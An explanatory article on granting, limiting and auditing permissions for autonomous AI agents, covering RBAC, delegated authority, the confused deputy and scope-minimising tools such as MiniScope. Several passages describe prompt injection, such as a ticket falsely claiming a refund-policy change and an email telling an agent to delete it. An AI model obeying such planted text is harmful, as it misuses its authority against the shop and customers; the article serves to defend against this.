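# Role-based and direct permissions for autonomous agents: how to grant, limit and audit them

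## Permissions, roles and autonomous agents

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may do what to which data and machines. For example, a bank can let tellers enter deposits without letting them change last month's ledger. For decades, the users of these systems were people, or programs following steps that a programmer had written in advance. An autonomous agent is a newer kind of user, a program that receives a goal and chooses its own actions to reach it. Most current agents run on a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply. Agents act through tools, which are connections to other software that let them do things like look up an order or send a message. An agent's permissions determine what it can do with its tools.

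Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. When a customer's message comes in as a ticket, the agent reads it, looks up the order and checks the order against the shop's refund policy. If the policy covers the case, the agent issues a refund. It then replies to the customer. This work requires five permissions: to read tickets, reply to tickets, read orders, issue refunds and reverse refunds. The last is for the rare refund issued by mistake. The agent doesn't need to change prices, open staff accounts or download the customer list.

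### The basic terms

A *principal* is anything that can hold permissions, whether a person, a program or an agent. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder defined a principal as the entity that receives authorisations, and concluded that it is therefore also "the unit of accountability in a computer system". In a log of refunds, for example, the principal is the name beside each entry.

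A *permission*, also called a privilege, access right or authorisation, is the right to perform one operation on one resource or class of resources. *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) allows for permissions as broad as access to an entire subnetwork and as narrow as access to a single field of a single record. "Read order 5512" and "read all orders" each count as one permission, so the number of permissions an account has can be a misleading measure of its power.

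An administrator can grant permissions in two basic ways. A *direct grant* assigns a permission directly to one named principal. A *role* is a named set of permissions that the administrator assigns as a unit. A *session* is a period of work in which a principal uses some or all of its roles.

A principal's *effective permissions* are everything it can do once all the grants, inheritance and limits are combined. *Excess permissions* are the effective permissions that the task does not require, and the *excess share* is the number of excess permissions divided by the total. If the refund agent can do seven things and needs five of them, its excess share is 2/7, or about 29%. The figure depends on what counts as the task. For example, the permission to reverse a refund is needed over a year of refund work but is almost always excess for a single ticket.

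*Least privilege* is the principle that a principal should hold only the permissions its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder's paper included it among its design principles and applied it to programs as well as people. In *Role-Based Access Controls*, Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992) divided it into three steps: identify the job, determine the smallest set of privileges it requires, and confine the user to that set. They reasoned that nobody can get around the organisation's policy with a privilege the user doesn't have. If the refund agent has no permission to export the customer list, neither a bug nor a stranger can make it export the list under its own identity.

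### The core role-based model

Role-based access control (RBAC) grants permissions to roles and assigns those roles to principals. Sandhu and colleagues defined its core model, RBAC0, using a few sets and relations. The right-hand column below lists their values for the shop, where the agent has two roles, Ticket Desk and Payments.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| U | users, that is, principals | the refund agent, the human clerks |
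| R | roles | Ticket Desk, Payments |
| P | permissions | read a ticket, issue a refund, and so on |
| S | sessions | the agent's work on this morning's tickets |
| UA ⊆ U × R | user-to-role assignment: who has which role | (refund agent, Payments) |
| PA ⊆ P × R | permission-to-role assignment: what each role contains | (issue a refund, Payments) |
| user(s) | the one user to whom session s belongs | the refund agent |
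| roles(s) | the roles active in session s, chosen from those the user has | Ticket Desk and Payments |

Both assignment relations are many-to-many. A user may have several roles and a role several users; a role contains many permissions, and the same permission may sit in many roles. The permissions available in a session are then the union over its active roles:

permissions(s) = ⋃<sub>r ∈ roles(s)</sub> { p : (p, r) ∈ PA }

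A session has every permission contained in its active roles, with duplicates counted once. Suppose Ticket Desk contains three permissions (read a ticket, reply to a ticket, read an order) and Payments contains five (read an order, issue a refund, reverse a refund, change a customer's payout account, export the payment ledger). "Read an order" appears in both, so a session with both roles active has 3 + 5 − 1 = 7 permissions. The agent needs only five of them, and doesn't need to change payout accounts or export the ledger.

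The model supports least privilege through sessions, in which a user can leave a powerful role inactive until a task requires it. With only Ticket Desk active, the agent has just the three permissions it needs for that work, but it cannot issue refunds. To do so, it must activate Payments, which also lets it export the ledger, because the core model has no way to activate part of a role. An administrator can prevent this by splitting the role, limiting it, or granting the refund permission directly. Adding another role cannot remove a permission, because permissions in this model are always positive; Sandhu and colleagues treat a denial as a separate constraint.

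They also let the user choose which roles are active. That is reasonable for an employee who wants to avoid accidents. But if the user is an agent that chooses its own active roles, deactivating a role offers little protection once something has misled the agent, because it can reactivate the role.

*Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) describes the permissions available to a user as those of the roles active across all of that user's sessions. An agent that opens one session with Ticket Desk and another with Payments therefore has all seven permissions. In one of the paper's examples, an employee called John has the permissions of his roles and some "directly assigned" to him. The formula above leaves out direct grants, so calculating John's effective permissions means adding them, along with any permissions his roles inherit from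 other roles.

### From a conference paper to a standard

RBAC began as an argument against the military view of computer security. In its 1983 evaluation criteria, the American defence department recognised two kinds of access control. Under discretionary control, a user who controls a file decides who else may use it. Mandatory control compares a sensitivity label on the information with the user's clearance. Ferraiolo and Kuhn, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argued that discretionary control, then the usual recommendation for civilians, was wrong for many companies and agencies. They argued that because the organisation owns the records its employees work on, it should decide who gets access, according to people's jobs. For example, a hospital can let a doctor prescribe, but the doctor may not pass that permission on to a nurse.

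Their model had three rules. A subject (the party acting) can carry out a transaction only if it has an active role, it is authorised for that role, and the role allows the transaction. These conditions are necessary but may not be sufficient, so having the role may not be enough. For example, a trainee supervisor can have the Supervisor role but be restricted to using only part of it.

"Transaction" here means a procedure together with the data it touches. In Ferraiolo and Kuhn's bank example, a teller entering a deposit and an accounting supervisor entering a correction need exactly the same read and write access to the same files, but they run different procedures, which write different entries to the log. The refund agent presents the same problem. Issuing a refund and reversing one might both involve writing a row in the payments table, so a permission phrased as "write to the payments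 table" would cover both and much else. Sandhu and colleagues later called for a similar distinction, in which an administrator should be able to give a role the credit operation on an account without also giving it debit.

Roles were attractive because they reduced administrative work. What a job involves changes less often than who does it. If 40 clerks each need the same five permissions, granting them directly takes 200 assignments. Using a role takes 45, five to give the role its permissions and 40 to give the clerks the role. After that, adding or removing a clerk takes one change. Ferraiolo and Kuhn thought that for organisations with high staff turnover a role-based policy was "the only logical choice". It is disputed whether the saving carries over to agents, each of which may do a job that no other principal does.

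The 1996 framework of Sandhu and colleagues added two optional layers to the core: role hierarchies, in which one role inherits from another, and constraints, such as a rule that nobody may have two conflicting roles. It also distinguished roles from the user groups that operating systems already had, which are typically lists of people. In Unix it is easy to see who belongs to a group, but finding out what the group can do generally means searching the entire file system. They suggested that, for a true role, it should be about equally easy to find out who has it and what it allows them to do.

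The standard kept only part of that test. Sandhu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn presented a unified model at a workshop in 2000, which NIST's *RBAC Library* lists as the initial proposal for the standard. A fuller version followed in 2001. It requires a core system to be able to show which roles a user has and which users have a role. The system does not have to be able to show which permissions a role contains because, as Ferraiolo and colleagues conceded, many well-accepted products could not do it. A product can therefore meet the core requirements and still leave an auditor unable to list what a role allows.

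The American National Standards Institute and its information technology committee, INCITS, adopted the model as a national standard on February 11, 2004, according to NIST. *A Critique of the ANSI Standard on Role-Based Access Control* argued that the standard had design flaws and technical errors that could lead vendors to build systems with different semantics under the same name. A revision came out in 2012. The scope statement of ANSI's *Information Technology* (2012) limits the base standard to constraints that a system can evaluate locally, mainly separation of duties. A companion standard adds external conditions, which may change in real time.

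Sandhu and colleagues wrote that the concept of a user in RBAC could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents such as robots", but they limited it to human beings for simplicity. Five years later Ferraiolo and colleagues did the same. Sandhu and colleagues also acknowledged two limits of RBAC. An administrator can configure it in a way that violates least privilege, and it does not control sequences of operations, such as the steps from a purchase request to a purchase order. In the shop, a role can allow the agent to read orders and issue refunds, but it cannot require the agent to read an order before refunding it or limit the agent to one refund per order.

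### What changes when the principal is an agent

That last gap is tolerable with an ordinary program because the sequence of actions is in the code. A reviewer can read a conventional refund script, see that it looks up the order before it pays, list the calls it makes and grant exactly those. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent mechanisms, Zhou and Zhang (2026) say that agents differ because they assemble their sequence of actions from text at run time. The person granting permissions therefore knows the goal but not the steps the agent will take.

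Different routes to one goal can need different permissions. In Zhou and Zhang's running example, an assistant must prepare a report from approved records. It can process the records locally or send them to a hosted service, which discloses them to another party. Permission to read the records does not imply permission to send them anywhere. Similarly, the refund agent might resolve a puzzling payment by rereading the order or by searching the whole payment ledger, and the smallest sufficient set of permissions depends on which it chooses. A correct outcome does not prove that the agent behaved well, because it may have gone through a hundred other people's payments to give the customer the right refund.

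The agent also reads text written by strangers. A language model receives its operator's instructions, the customer's ticket and the order record as one run of text, and it has no reliable way to separate the parts it should follow from the rest. *Prompt injection* means planting instructions in material that a model will read, to try to make the model follow them. A customer might end a complaint about a broken kettle by claiming that the refund policy changed this morning and that support systems should now refund every order on the account. If the agent complies, each refund request reaches the payment system from the right principal with a valid permission, so the permission check passes.

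As Zhou and Zhang put it, the underlying requirement is that information may influence an agent's decisions without giving the agent any authority. For example, an agent can learn from a ticket that a kettle arrived broken, but the ticket cannot approve a refund. This requirement is hard to enforce because the system has to track where each piece of information came from and what that source is allowed to affect.

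Permissions do not prevent prompt injection, but they limit the harm it can do. With its five permissions, the misled agent can issue refunds it should not and read orders unrelated to the ticket. If it has all seven permissions from the two roles above, it can also redirect a customer's payouts and export the ledger. Removing the two excess permissions prevents those last two harms but not the bad refunds, because the agent's job is to issue refunds. Least privilege at the level of whole permissions is therefore only part of a defence. The shop would also want to limit the refund amount, or which order the agent can access for a given ticket.

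Agents also act much faster than people. An employee may go years without noticing an unnecessary permission, but an agent that meets an obstacle can try one tool after another within seconds. If each refund call takes one second, a mistaken agent can issue 3,600 refunds in an hour. Retrying a legitimate refund can also cause harm. If the request times out and the agent cannot tell whether the money was sent, a second attempt may pay the customer twice, even though the agent had a valid permission both times. Zhou and Zhang list such retries among the effects that a check on the first call cannot settle. They also list helper agents that continue after the main agent has changed its plan, and stored copies of data that remain readable after access to the original has ended. For example, withdrawing the refund agent's permission to read orders does not delete its copies of orders it has already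 read.

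## Deciding whose authority the agent acts under

Someone has to decide which account an agent uses before deciding what it may do. The refund agent makes each request under the name of a principal, and the shop's systems look up that principal's permissions. If the name is a manager's, the agent can do whatever the manager can. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a system should check more than the principal's credential (a password, digital key or other proof of identity). For each tool call, they want the system to establish whose authority the call uses, for what task, and how that authority reached the agent.

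### Four arrangements

An agent can sign in as a person, share an account with other programs, use an account of its own, or use its own account while acting for a named user.

| Arrangement | Name in the logs | When a person leaves | What the agent can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's credentials | The person | The agent stops when the company closes that person's account | Everything the person can |
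| A shared service account | The account, with no sign of which program or person was behind the request | Nothing changes; anyone who kept a copy of the key can still use it | Everything that any program on the account needs |
| The agent's own identity | The agent | The agent keeps its access but may lose its responsible owner | Its own permissions, whoever is asking |
| The agent's own identity, acting for a user | The agent and the user | The agent loses that person's access and can still work for others | Only what both of them may do |

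Having an agent sign in as a person takes the least work to set up, but it leaves a poor record. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, calls this impersonation and reports that services often log an agent's calls exactly as they log the user's own. If a large refund goes out under a clerk's name, the log entry won't show whether the clerk or the agent issued it. The agent's work also depends on that person's employment. South gives the example of an agent that spends days or weeks setting up a new employee's equipment, personnel record and benefits. If the agent runs on the login of the personnel officer who started it, and that officer resigns, the work stops.

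A service account is an account made for software. It keeps working when employees leave, but when several programs share one, it is hard to trace a request back to its origin. Michael Scott, the head of security at the data company Immuta, says in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* that a log entry for a service account doesn't show who authorised the access or why anyone needed it. Sharing also makes it harder to shut out one misbehaving agent, as Microsoft warns in its security guidance, because changing the key cuts off every other program that uses it. A shared account also has the combined permissions of all its programs, so if the refund agent shares one with a stock-forecasting program, it can read the supplier contracts that the forecasts need.

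Microsoft recommends giving each agent a dedicated identity, with a written purpose and a named human owner. The agent then keeps working when staff leave, although the shop has to appoint a new owner if the current one leaves. South warns that a long-lived identity is also valuable to an attacker, who could use it across several systems for a long time. Cancelling the identity's current credential may not be enough, because its registration and access remain. The shop has to remove the identity itself from every system that recognises it.

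An agent that acts for a named user has to identify both the user and itself. It can do this with an access token, a digital pass that a service checks when a request arrives. In the design South recommends, one field of the token identifies the user and another identifies the agent, so the service can log both. When the user leaves, the company can stop the agent from acting for that person without affecting its work for anyone else. In practice, this may be slow. South calls revocation "largely unsolved" in systems where agents pass other agents copies of a token with narrower permissions, because there is no immediate way to cancel the copies.

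### Requiring both permissions, or accepting either

When an agent acts for a user, the safe rule is to allow only what both of them may do. If E(u) is the set of the user's effective permissions and E(a) is the agent's, then

allowed(u, a) = E(u) ∩ E(a)

Suppose the refund agent has the five permissions it needs. A junior clerk with the Ticket Desk role has three of them: reading tickets, replying to tickets and reading orders. When the agent acts for the clerk, it can do those three things but can't issue a refund. A payments supervisor has both roles, which together grant all seven of the shop's permissions. When the agent acts for the supervisor, it can use all five of its own permissions, but it can't export the payment ledger or change a payout account, because the supervisor's permissions don't add to its own.

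A system that accepts either party's authority computes the union, E(u) ∪ E(a). The junior clerk can issue and reverse refunds by asking the agent, and the agent can export the ledger whenever its user is a supervisor. Few designers would choose this rule, but it can arise by accident, for example when a service tries the agent's permissions first and falls back on the user's if those are insufficient.

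The agent is limited to the permissions it shares with the user only if the service that receives the request enforces that limit. If a payment system checks only the agent's permissions, the user's name in the token improves the log but doesn't limit the agent.

### The confused deputy

Suppose the shop has given the refund agent the whole Payments role, with its seven permissions, and any employee can message the agent. A junior clerk who is not allowed to see the payment ledger asks the agent to export last month's ledger to help with a complaint.

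If the agent uses the clerk's credentials, the payment system rejects the export because the clerk lacks permission. If the agent uses a shared service account or its own identity, the payment system sends the ledger because that account or identity has permission to export it. The clerk can then read every customer's payments in the chat window, and the payment system's log doesn't record the clerk's name. If the agent acts on the clerk's behalf and the system requires both to have permission, the export fails and the log records both identities.

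When the export succeeds, the agent is a *confused deputy*, a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. An ordinary request can be enough to do this, and the clerk may not know that the ledger is off limits. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which recounts what Hardy called a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

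Tymshare's customers used a compiler that was stored in a directory called SYSX and recorded usage statistics in a file there. The staff had therefore given the compiler a licence to write to files in that directory. The compiler also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system opened the file because the compiler had a licence for the directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

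Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having "authority stemming from two sources", the user and the licence. It was supposed to use the licence for the statistics and the user's authority for the debugging output, but it had no way to indicate to the operating system which it was using. He rejected the obvious fix, checking the file name, because the directory's name didn't exist when the programmers wrote that code, the billing file was not the only sensitive file in the directory, and some users might have a legitimate reason to write there.

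Requiring both permissions would have protected the billing file, but it would also have broken the compiler, which had to write to a statistics file that its users were not supposed to modify. The intersection rule therefore suits actions that a program takes on a user's behalf, but the program needs its own authority for its internal tasks. For example, the refund agent might keep a record of its decisions that no clerk can edit. Tymshare first solved this by letting the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use for each request, but some applications soon needed more than two.

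Hardy preferred *capabilities*, references that both identify a resource and authorise their holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would have a separate one for the statistics. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file, and so could not pass one to the compiler. In the shop, the ticket system could give the agent a reference that opens only order 5512, instead of an order number and permission to read all orders.

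*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines a confused deputy by four conditions: the user lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the privilege as a result. The ledger export meets all four. Least privilege would have prevented the export, but it would not stop the agent from issuing a refund for a clerk who is not allowed to issue one. The system has to take account of who is asking to prevent that.

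Instructing a language model to refuse requests from junior staff is weak protection. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), developers generally do not train models to question the authority of the person giving a prompt. The same problem arises when the request comes from another agent. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) includes "delegated authorization violation" among 13 risks of agents working together in companies, and tests for it by comparing what an agent discloses with a list of the fields the requester may receive. One of the repairs it suggests is to pass the requester's permissions along with the delegated task, so that the surrounding software does the check instead of the model.

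Even when the system requires both permissions, an agent can reveal restricted information, because the person who makes a request may not be the only one who sees the answer. South gives the example of a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a group chat. The agent is allowed to see salaries when it acts for the officer, but other members of the chat may not be. To be safe, the agent would have to use only the permissions that everyone in the chat shares, and South reports that no standard method for this exists.

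The other is prompt injection. If a payments supervisor has the agent work through a queue of tickets, and one contains a planted instruction to issue a refund, the intersection of their permissions allows it because both the supervisor and the agent may issue refunds. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a variant of the confused deputy in which the agent acts on text from an untrusted source with the human user's authority. They propose checking both who delegated the authority for an action and where the content that prompted it came from.

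### How products implement the choice

Microsoft Entra, which companies use to manage accounts and access, has a system for agents called Entra Agent ID. Its documentation describes two kinds of permission. With a delegated permission, the agent acts for a signed-in user. Microsoft's example is an agent that schedules meetings for Alice and can manage only her calendar. With an application permission, the agent acts on its own authority, often across the whole organisation. An agent that draws organisation charts might have permission to read every employee's profile, but Microsoft would not let it edit them.

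Delegated permissions work much like the intersection rule. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* explains that the agent needs its own delegated permissions and a token for the signed-in user, which it must receive from another application. The token keeps the user's identity and adds the identity of the agent's blueprint, the template from which an administrator creates agents. Microsoft says this lets a service apply its policies to both the user and the application.

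Microsoft also blocks some powerful permissions for agents. An agent cannot have the Global Administrator, Privileged Role Administrator or User Administrator role, and even an administrator cannot consent to the blocked permissions. Microsoft's reason is that many of these powers are meant for a careful human administrator.

The block still leaves some powerful roles and permissions available to agents. Microsoft describes the roles it allows as lower-privileged, but they include Exchange Administrator and SharePoint Administrator, which control a company's email and shared files. In Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026), a tester tried to assign 1,041 permissions to agents, and Entra allowed 944 of them, or about 91%. Many of those may be harmless, so the percentage doesn't measure risk, but the firm classed six as dangerous. An administrator therefore can't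 assume that a permission is safe for an agent just because Entra allows it.

A separate identity doesn't guarantee a readable log either. According to Microsoft's FAQ, audit logs don't distinguish agents from other identities by default. An agent's actions appear as an application's, or as a user's if the agent has a user account, and the administrator has to look up the identifier to tell them apart. Another page of Microsoft's documentation describes an agentType property that identifies agents in the audit log, but an auditor has to know to look for it.

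In *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) advises its customers to place different limits on different identities. The service identity, the account under which the agent's software runs, should carry the broad limits. The transaction identity covers a single call or task and carries the narrow limits, through credentials that expire after 15 to 60 minutes. The user identity travels with the request so that the receiving service can apply the user's own limits.

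In the shop, the service identity might rule out any change to prices, the transaction identity might restrict the agent to order 5512, and the user identity might determine whether the clerk may issue refunds. A request has to pass all three checks. AWS notes that the user's permissions can limit an operation even if the agent's gateway, which forwards its requests, has access to the target service. But the gateway only passes on the user's identity, so the target service has to check the user's permissions.

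ServiceNow, which makes software that companies use to manage internal requests, lets an agent's identity be set in one of two ways. *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* describes both. By default, an agent runs as a "dynamic user" and takes on the identity and roles of whoever invokes it. An agent that runs as an "AI user" has a fixed identity with its own roles. ServiceNow offers the AI user for work that needs more privileges than the person asking has, and it states that such a run will succeed even when a lower-privileged user starts it.

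Running an agent as an AI user deliberately creates the condition for a confused deputy. The safeguard is a separate list of the roles a person must have to start the agent, but this list does not limit what the agent does afterwards. If a workflow running as an AI user then calls a second agent, ServiceNow checks the workflow's roles instead of the employee's, so a junior employee who passes the first check is not checked again.

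ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents* describes how an agent that runs as a dynamic user receives only those of the user's roles that also appear on an approved list. Because the mask filters whole roles rather than individual permissions, it can allow too much or too little. If a supervisor has the Payments role and the list includes it, the agent gets every permission in that role, including the right to export the ledger. If a senior clerk's permission to read orders comes from the Senior Desk role, but the list includes only Ticket Desk, the agent cannot read orders for that clerk, even though both roles contain the permission.

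### The case for borrowing a person's permissions

There are good reasons to let an agent use whatever its user may use. The company has already decided what each employee can see, so it doesn't have to decide again for every agent. When an employee changes jobs, the agent's access changes too. Most importantly, the agent cannot access anything its user can't, so the junior clerk cannot use it to read the ledger. The agent can act with the clerk's permissions without having the clerk's password, and the log can still record its actions under its own name, which removes the main objection to impersonation.

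An agent that inherits all of a user's permissions has far more access than any one task needs. If a supervisor with 60 permissions asks an agent to summarise a ticket, and the task needs only one of them, the agent has 59 it doesn't need. ServiceNow gives this excess as its reason for role masking, which keeps an agent from inheriting every role in the user's session. Scott argues in the Help Net Security interview that companies should trust an agent less than the employee who uses it, because the agent may complete a task in ways nobody anticipated when the employee received the access. This is a practitioner's judgement, not a measurement, but it fits the way agents choose their steps at run time.

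The two sides worry about different failures. Borrowed permissions stop a user from gaining extra access through the agent, but they don't stop a mistaken or misled agent from using the access the user already has. The intersection rule addresses both problems, but only if someone has worked out a narrow set of permissions for the agent, which is the work that borrowing was supposed to avoid.

Some agents also exist to do things that the requester is not allowed to do. A customer cannot issue a refund in the shop's payment system, but the refund agent can when the policy allows it. The intersection of the agent's permissions with the customer's would be empty, so the agent needs its own identity and permissions for customer tickets. The software around it should restrict each task to the orders of the customer who wrote the ticket. When a clerk instructs the agent, it should act for that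 clerk, under the intersection rule.

The refund agent then has two modes. The software that receives each request should select the mode, based on whether the request came from the ticket queue or from a signed-in clerk. If the model made the selection, a customer could write a ticket that caused the model to select the wrong mode.

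## Working out which permissions the task needs

The intersection rule protects the shop only if the agent's own permissions are narrow, and someone has to list those permissions before granting any. The refund agent's list has five entries, which a person could work out from the job description, a plan for doing the work, or a record of trial runs.

An entry can name the right tool and still be too broad. Surapani and colleagues say designers must define least privilege at several levels, including which tools an agent can see, which arguments it may pass to them (values such as an order number or an amount), and how much data comes back to the model. The entry "Issue refunds" specifies only the tool. A fuller entry would also cap each refund at the price paid and limit the tool's response to a confirmation instead of the whole payment record.

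### Listing permissions from the job description

Working from the job description doesn't require a running agent. Somebody breaks the job into tasks, lists the operation and resource each one needs, and matches them against the documentation of the available tools. *AgentCap* (2026), a system that checks agents' tool calls, based its test policies on the tool descriptions and the users' tasks in this way. It froze each policy before any agent ran, so that the policy couldn't be fitted to the attacks that followed. The policies also named steps an agent must complete before it changes anything. In the shop, such a policy could make the agent read an order before refunding it, which a role alone can't do.

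Permission lists based on a job description tend to include too much, because the description covers everything the job might involve. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, describes the usual result, in which an agent gets its credentials at setup and then has, during every task, every tool its role might need. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) gives an example from programming. An agent fixing a failing test shouldn't also get write access to the pipeline, the automated system that builds and releases the software. A job description that says "maintain the code" could justify giving it that access.

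The list can also omit a permission the task needs. Its author may know the refund policy well but not know that the payment system requires a lookup of the original card payment before a refund. The agent would then fail on its first ticket. This is usually the safer mistake because someone notices it at once, but a hurried administrator may fix it by granting the whole Payments role.

### Deriving permissions from a proposed plan

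A plan gives more specific evidence because it covers one task instead of a whole job. After receiving the task, the agent lists the tool calls it expects to make, and other software looks up which permissions authorise those calls.

It also depends on a model's plan, which may be incomplete, because agents discover steps as they work, or may include steps that came from planted text. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding system in which the model predicts the permissions it will need before it has seen any of the project's files or any tool output. The surrounding software checks the prediction and makes it the limit for the whole task. This prevents instructions hidden in a file from raising the limit, but it also prevents the agent from raising it when a file reveals a real need for more permissions.

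Services rarely offer a separate permission for each method (an individual operation), which makes it harder to look up the permissions a task needs. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets outside software act on a user's account without the user's password. OAuth permissions come as *scopes*, each of which authorises a set of methods. A scope groups methods much as a role does, but the service's developers decide which ones. Several scopes may authorise the same method, so someone has to choose between them.

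### How MiniScope chooses the scopes

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) turns that choice into a calculation. The system first uses each service's public documentation to list the methods that each scope authorises. Scope B is broader than scope A if it authorises all of A's methods and at least one more. The algorithm then gives each scope the smallest broader scope as its parent, which produces a hierarchy with the broadest scopes at the top.

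Google Calendar has 37 methods and 17 scopes, which form a tree five levels high. The scopes' names are a poor guide to their positions. MiniScope puts the scope for reading events below the scope for reading public events, the reverse of what the names suggest, because the public-events scope authorises more methods. Ranking scopes by the number of methods they authorise can mislead, because a scope can allow more operations and still reach less of the user's data.

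A simple approach would be to take the narrowest scope for each call and combine them. Zhu and colleagues found that this doesn't guarantee the best answer, because scopes on different branches can authorise the same method. In Google Calendar, that is true of 24 of the 37 methods. They therefore use an integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which the unknowns are whole numbers and both the cost and the constraints are sums. For each scope v, the variable x<sub>v</sub> is 1 if the system chooses it and 0 if not. If C(e) is the set of scopes that authorise call e, the problem is to

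minimise Σ<sub>v</sub> cost(v) · x<sub>v</sub>

subject to Σ<sub>v ∈ C(e)</sub> x<sub>v</sub> ≥ 1 for every call e in the plan.

The constraint requires each call to be authorised by at least one chosen scope. Scopes that authorise more methods carry a larger penalty, so the solver tends to select narrow ones.

Suppose a customer's parcel hasn't arrived, and the refund agent plans two calls to the shop's order and payment service, one to track the delivery and one to issue a refund. The service offers three scopes. *Orders* has four methods (read, list and search orders, and track a delivery). *Refunds* has two (issue and reverse a refund). *Full access* has eight (those six, plus change payout accounts and export the ledger). The solver weights each scope by its number of methods, so it minimises 4x<sub>O</sub> + 2x<sub>R</sub> + 8x<sub>F</sub>, subject to x<sub>O</sub> + x<sub>F</sub> ≥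 1 for the tracking call and x<sub>R</sub> + x<sub>F</sub> ≥ 1 for the refund.

| Scopes chosen | Can track the delivery | Can issue the refund | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | Yes | No | 4 |
| Refunds | No | Yes | 2 |
| Orders and Refunds | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Full access | Yes | Yes | 8 |

Adding Full access to either of the other scopes only raises the cost, so the solver picks Orders and Refunds. The agent gets six methods for a plan that uses two, an excess share of 67%, but the available scopes can't cover the plan with fewer.

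The cost formula can also give a bad answer when scopes overlap. Suppose the developers let the Refunds scope read, list and search orders too, so that refund software can find them. Refunds now has a cost of 5, and the pair has a cost of 4 + 5 = 9, which is more than the 8 for Full access. The pair still authorises only six different methods, but the formula counts the three shared ones twice. The solver therefore chooses Full access, which gives the agent access to the payment ledger. Zhu and colleagues designed the solver to accept other cost models, and one that counted each method once would avoid this mistake.

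### When there is no single smallest set

Even a better count can't always identify the smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) compares sets by the operations they authorise. One set is smaller than another only if the larger set authorises all the same operations and more. Xu applied this test to the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. On Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's workplace services, between 29.8% and 33.3% of tasks had at least two minimal sets, neither of which authorised everything the other did. The figure was 3.2% for tasks built from Google's groupings of methods. Xu generated the tasks from the tables instead of observing agents at work, so real workloads may differ.

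One of Xu's examples is reading the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. Either of two scopes is sufficient. The first authorises 286 methods across 10 services and allows changes to BigQuery data. The second is read-only but authorises 565 methods across 27 services. The first would rank better by MiniScope's method count, but a company that worries more about damaged data than leaks would choose the second.

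Coarse risk ratings often don't distinguish between competing permissions. Microsoft gives almost every Graph permission a privilege level from 1 to 4, but in the two main ways of authorising an agent, 67.4% and 74.4% of the competing pairs had the same level. In one such pair, both permissions were at level 4, but one reached 355 endpoints (the addresses where a service accepts requests) and the other 11. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

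### What MiniScope achieved and what it cost

MiniScope leaves approval to the user. The agent starts with no permissions and submits its plan. The user can then allow the scopes that the solver selects, either once, for the session or permanently. MiniScope keeps the user's credentials away from the agent and checks every call against what the user has allowed. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to answer an email about an event, and the email contains an instruction to delete the email after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, which now needs full access to the mailbox. MiniScope has to ask the user for that access, and the user can refuse.

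To test the solver, Zhu and colleagues had a language model write requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. They gave five other models the plan for each request and the table of methods and scopes, and asked for the smallest sufficient set of scopes. Three commercial models from 2025 (GPT 5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) matched MiniScope's solution, which the test treated as optimal, for 70% to 83% of requests, and two open models did so for 20% to 34%. The models did worst on services with deep hierarchies and on plans that spanned several applications. In the multi-application plans, GPT 5's scopes authorised on average 1.12 times as many methods as MiniScope's, and those of the open model Qwen 3 authorised 2.19 times as many. Because the test used MiniScope's own solution as the standard, it could not reveal a fault in MiniScope's cost model.

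The researchers also examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that requested more permissions than their listed functions required. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 methods but needed only 32, so 36% were unnecessary. Its Google Calendar connector requested scopes covering 12 methods but needed only 5, so 58% were unnecessary. Both connectors were advertised as only reading data, but they could also modify and delete it.

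Working out the permissions with MiniScope added only 1% to 7% to the time an agent took. For plans spanning several applications, the agent took 4.91 seconds with no checks, 5.23 seconds with MiniScope and 20.50 seconds when GPT 5 chose the scopes. Using GPT 5 also cost about $0.063 per request. These times exclude the wait for the user's approval. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, between 18% and 60% of requests needed approval, depending on how cautious the simulated user was.

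Those approvals protect the user only if someone reads the requests. Anthropic found that users accepted about 93% of manual permission prompts, according to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026). That rate gives little reason to rely on users to catch a bad request, although it doesn't prove they were careless, since many of the requests may have been reasonable. Permanent approvals also accumulate. When MiniScope works out the scopes for a new plan, it keeps every scope the user has already granted, so a broad scope approved last month can cover a harmful plan today without another prompt.

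### Choosing the plan before the permissions

A solver can correctly calculate the permissions a plan needs even when the task could be done with fewer. In Zhou and Zhang's report example, the plan that uses the hosted service may need every permission requested. They argue that granting those permissions is still too much if processing the records locally would produce an equally good report.

They therefore want the agent to look first for a good enough plan that fits the permissions it already has. If g is the goal, Π<sub>q</sub>(g) is the set of plans that meet a quality threshold q, A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π requires, and G is the current grant, the agent should seek

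π ∈ Π<sub>q</sub>(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G.

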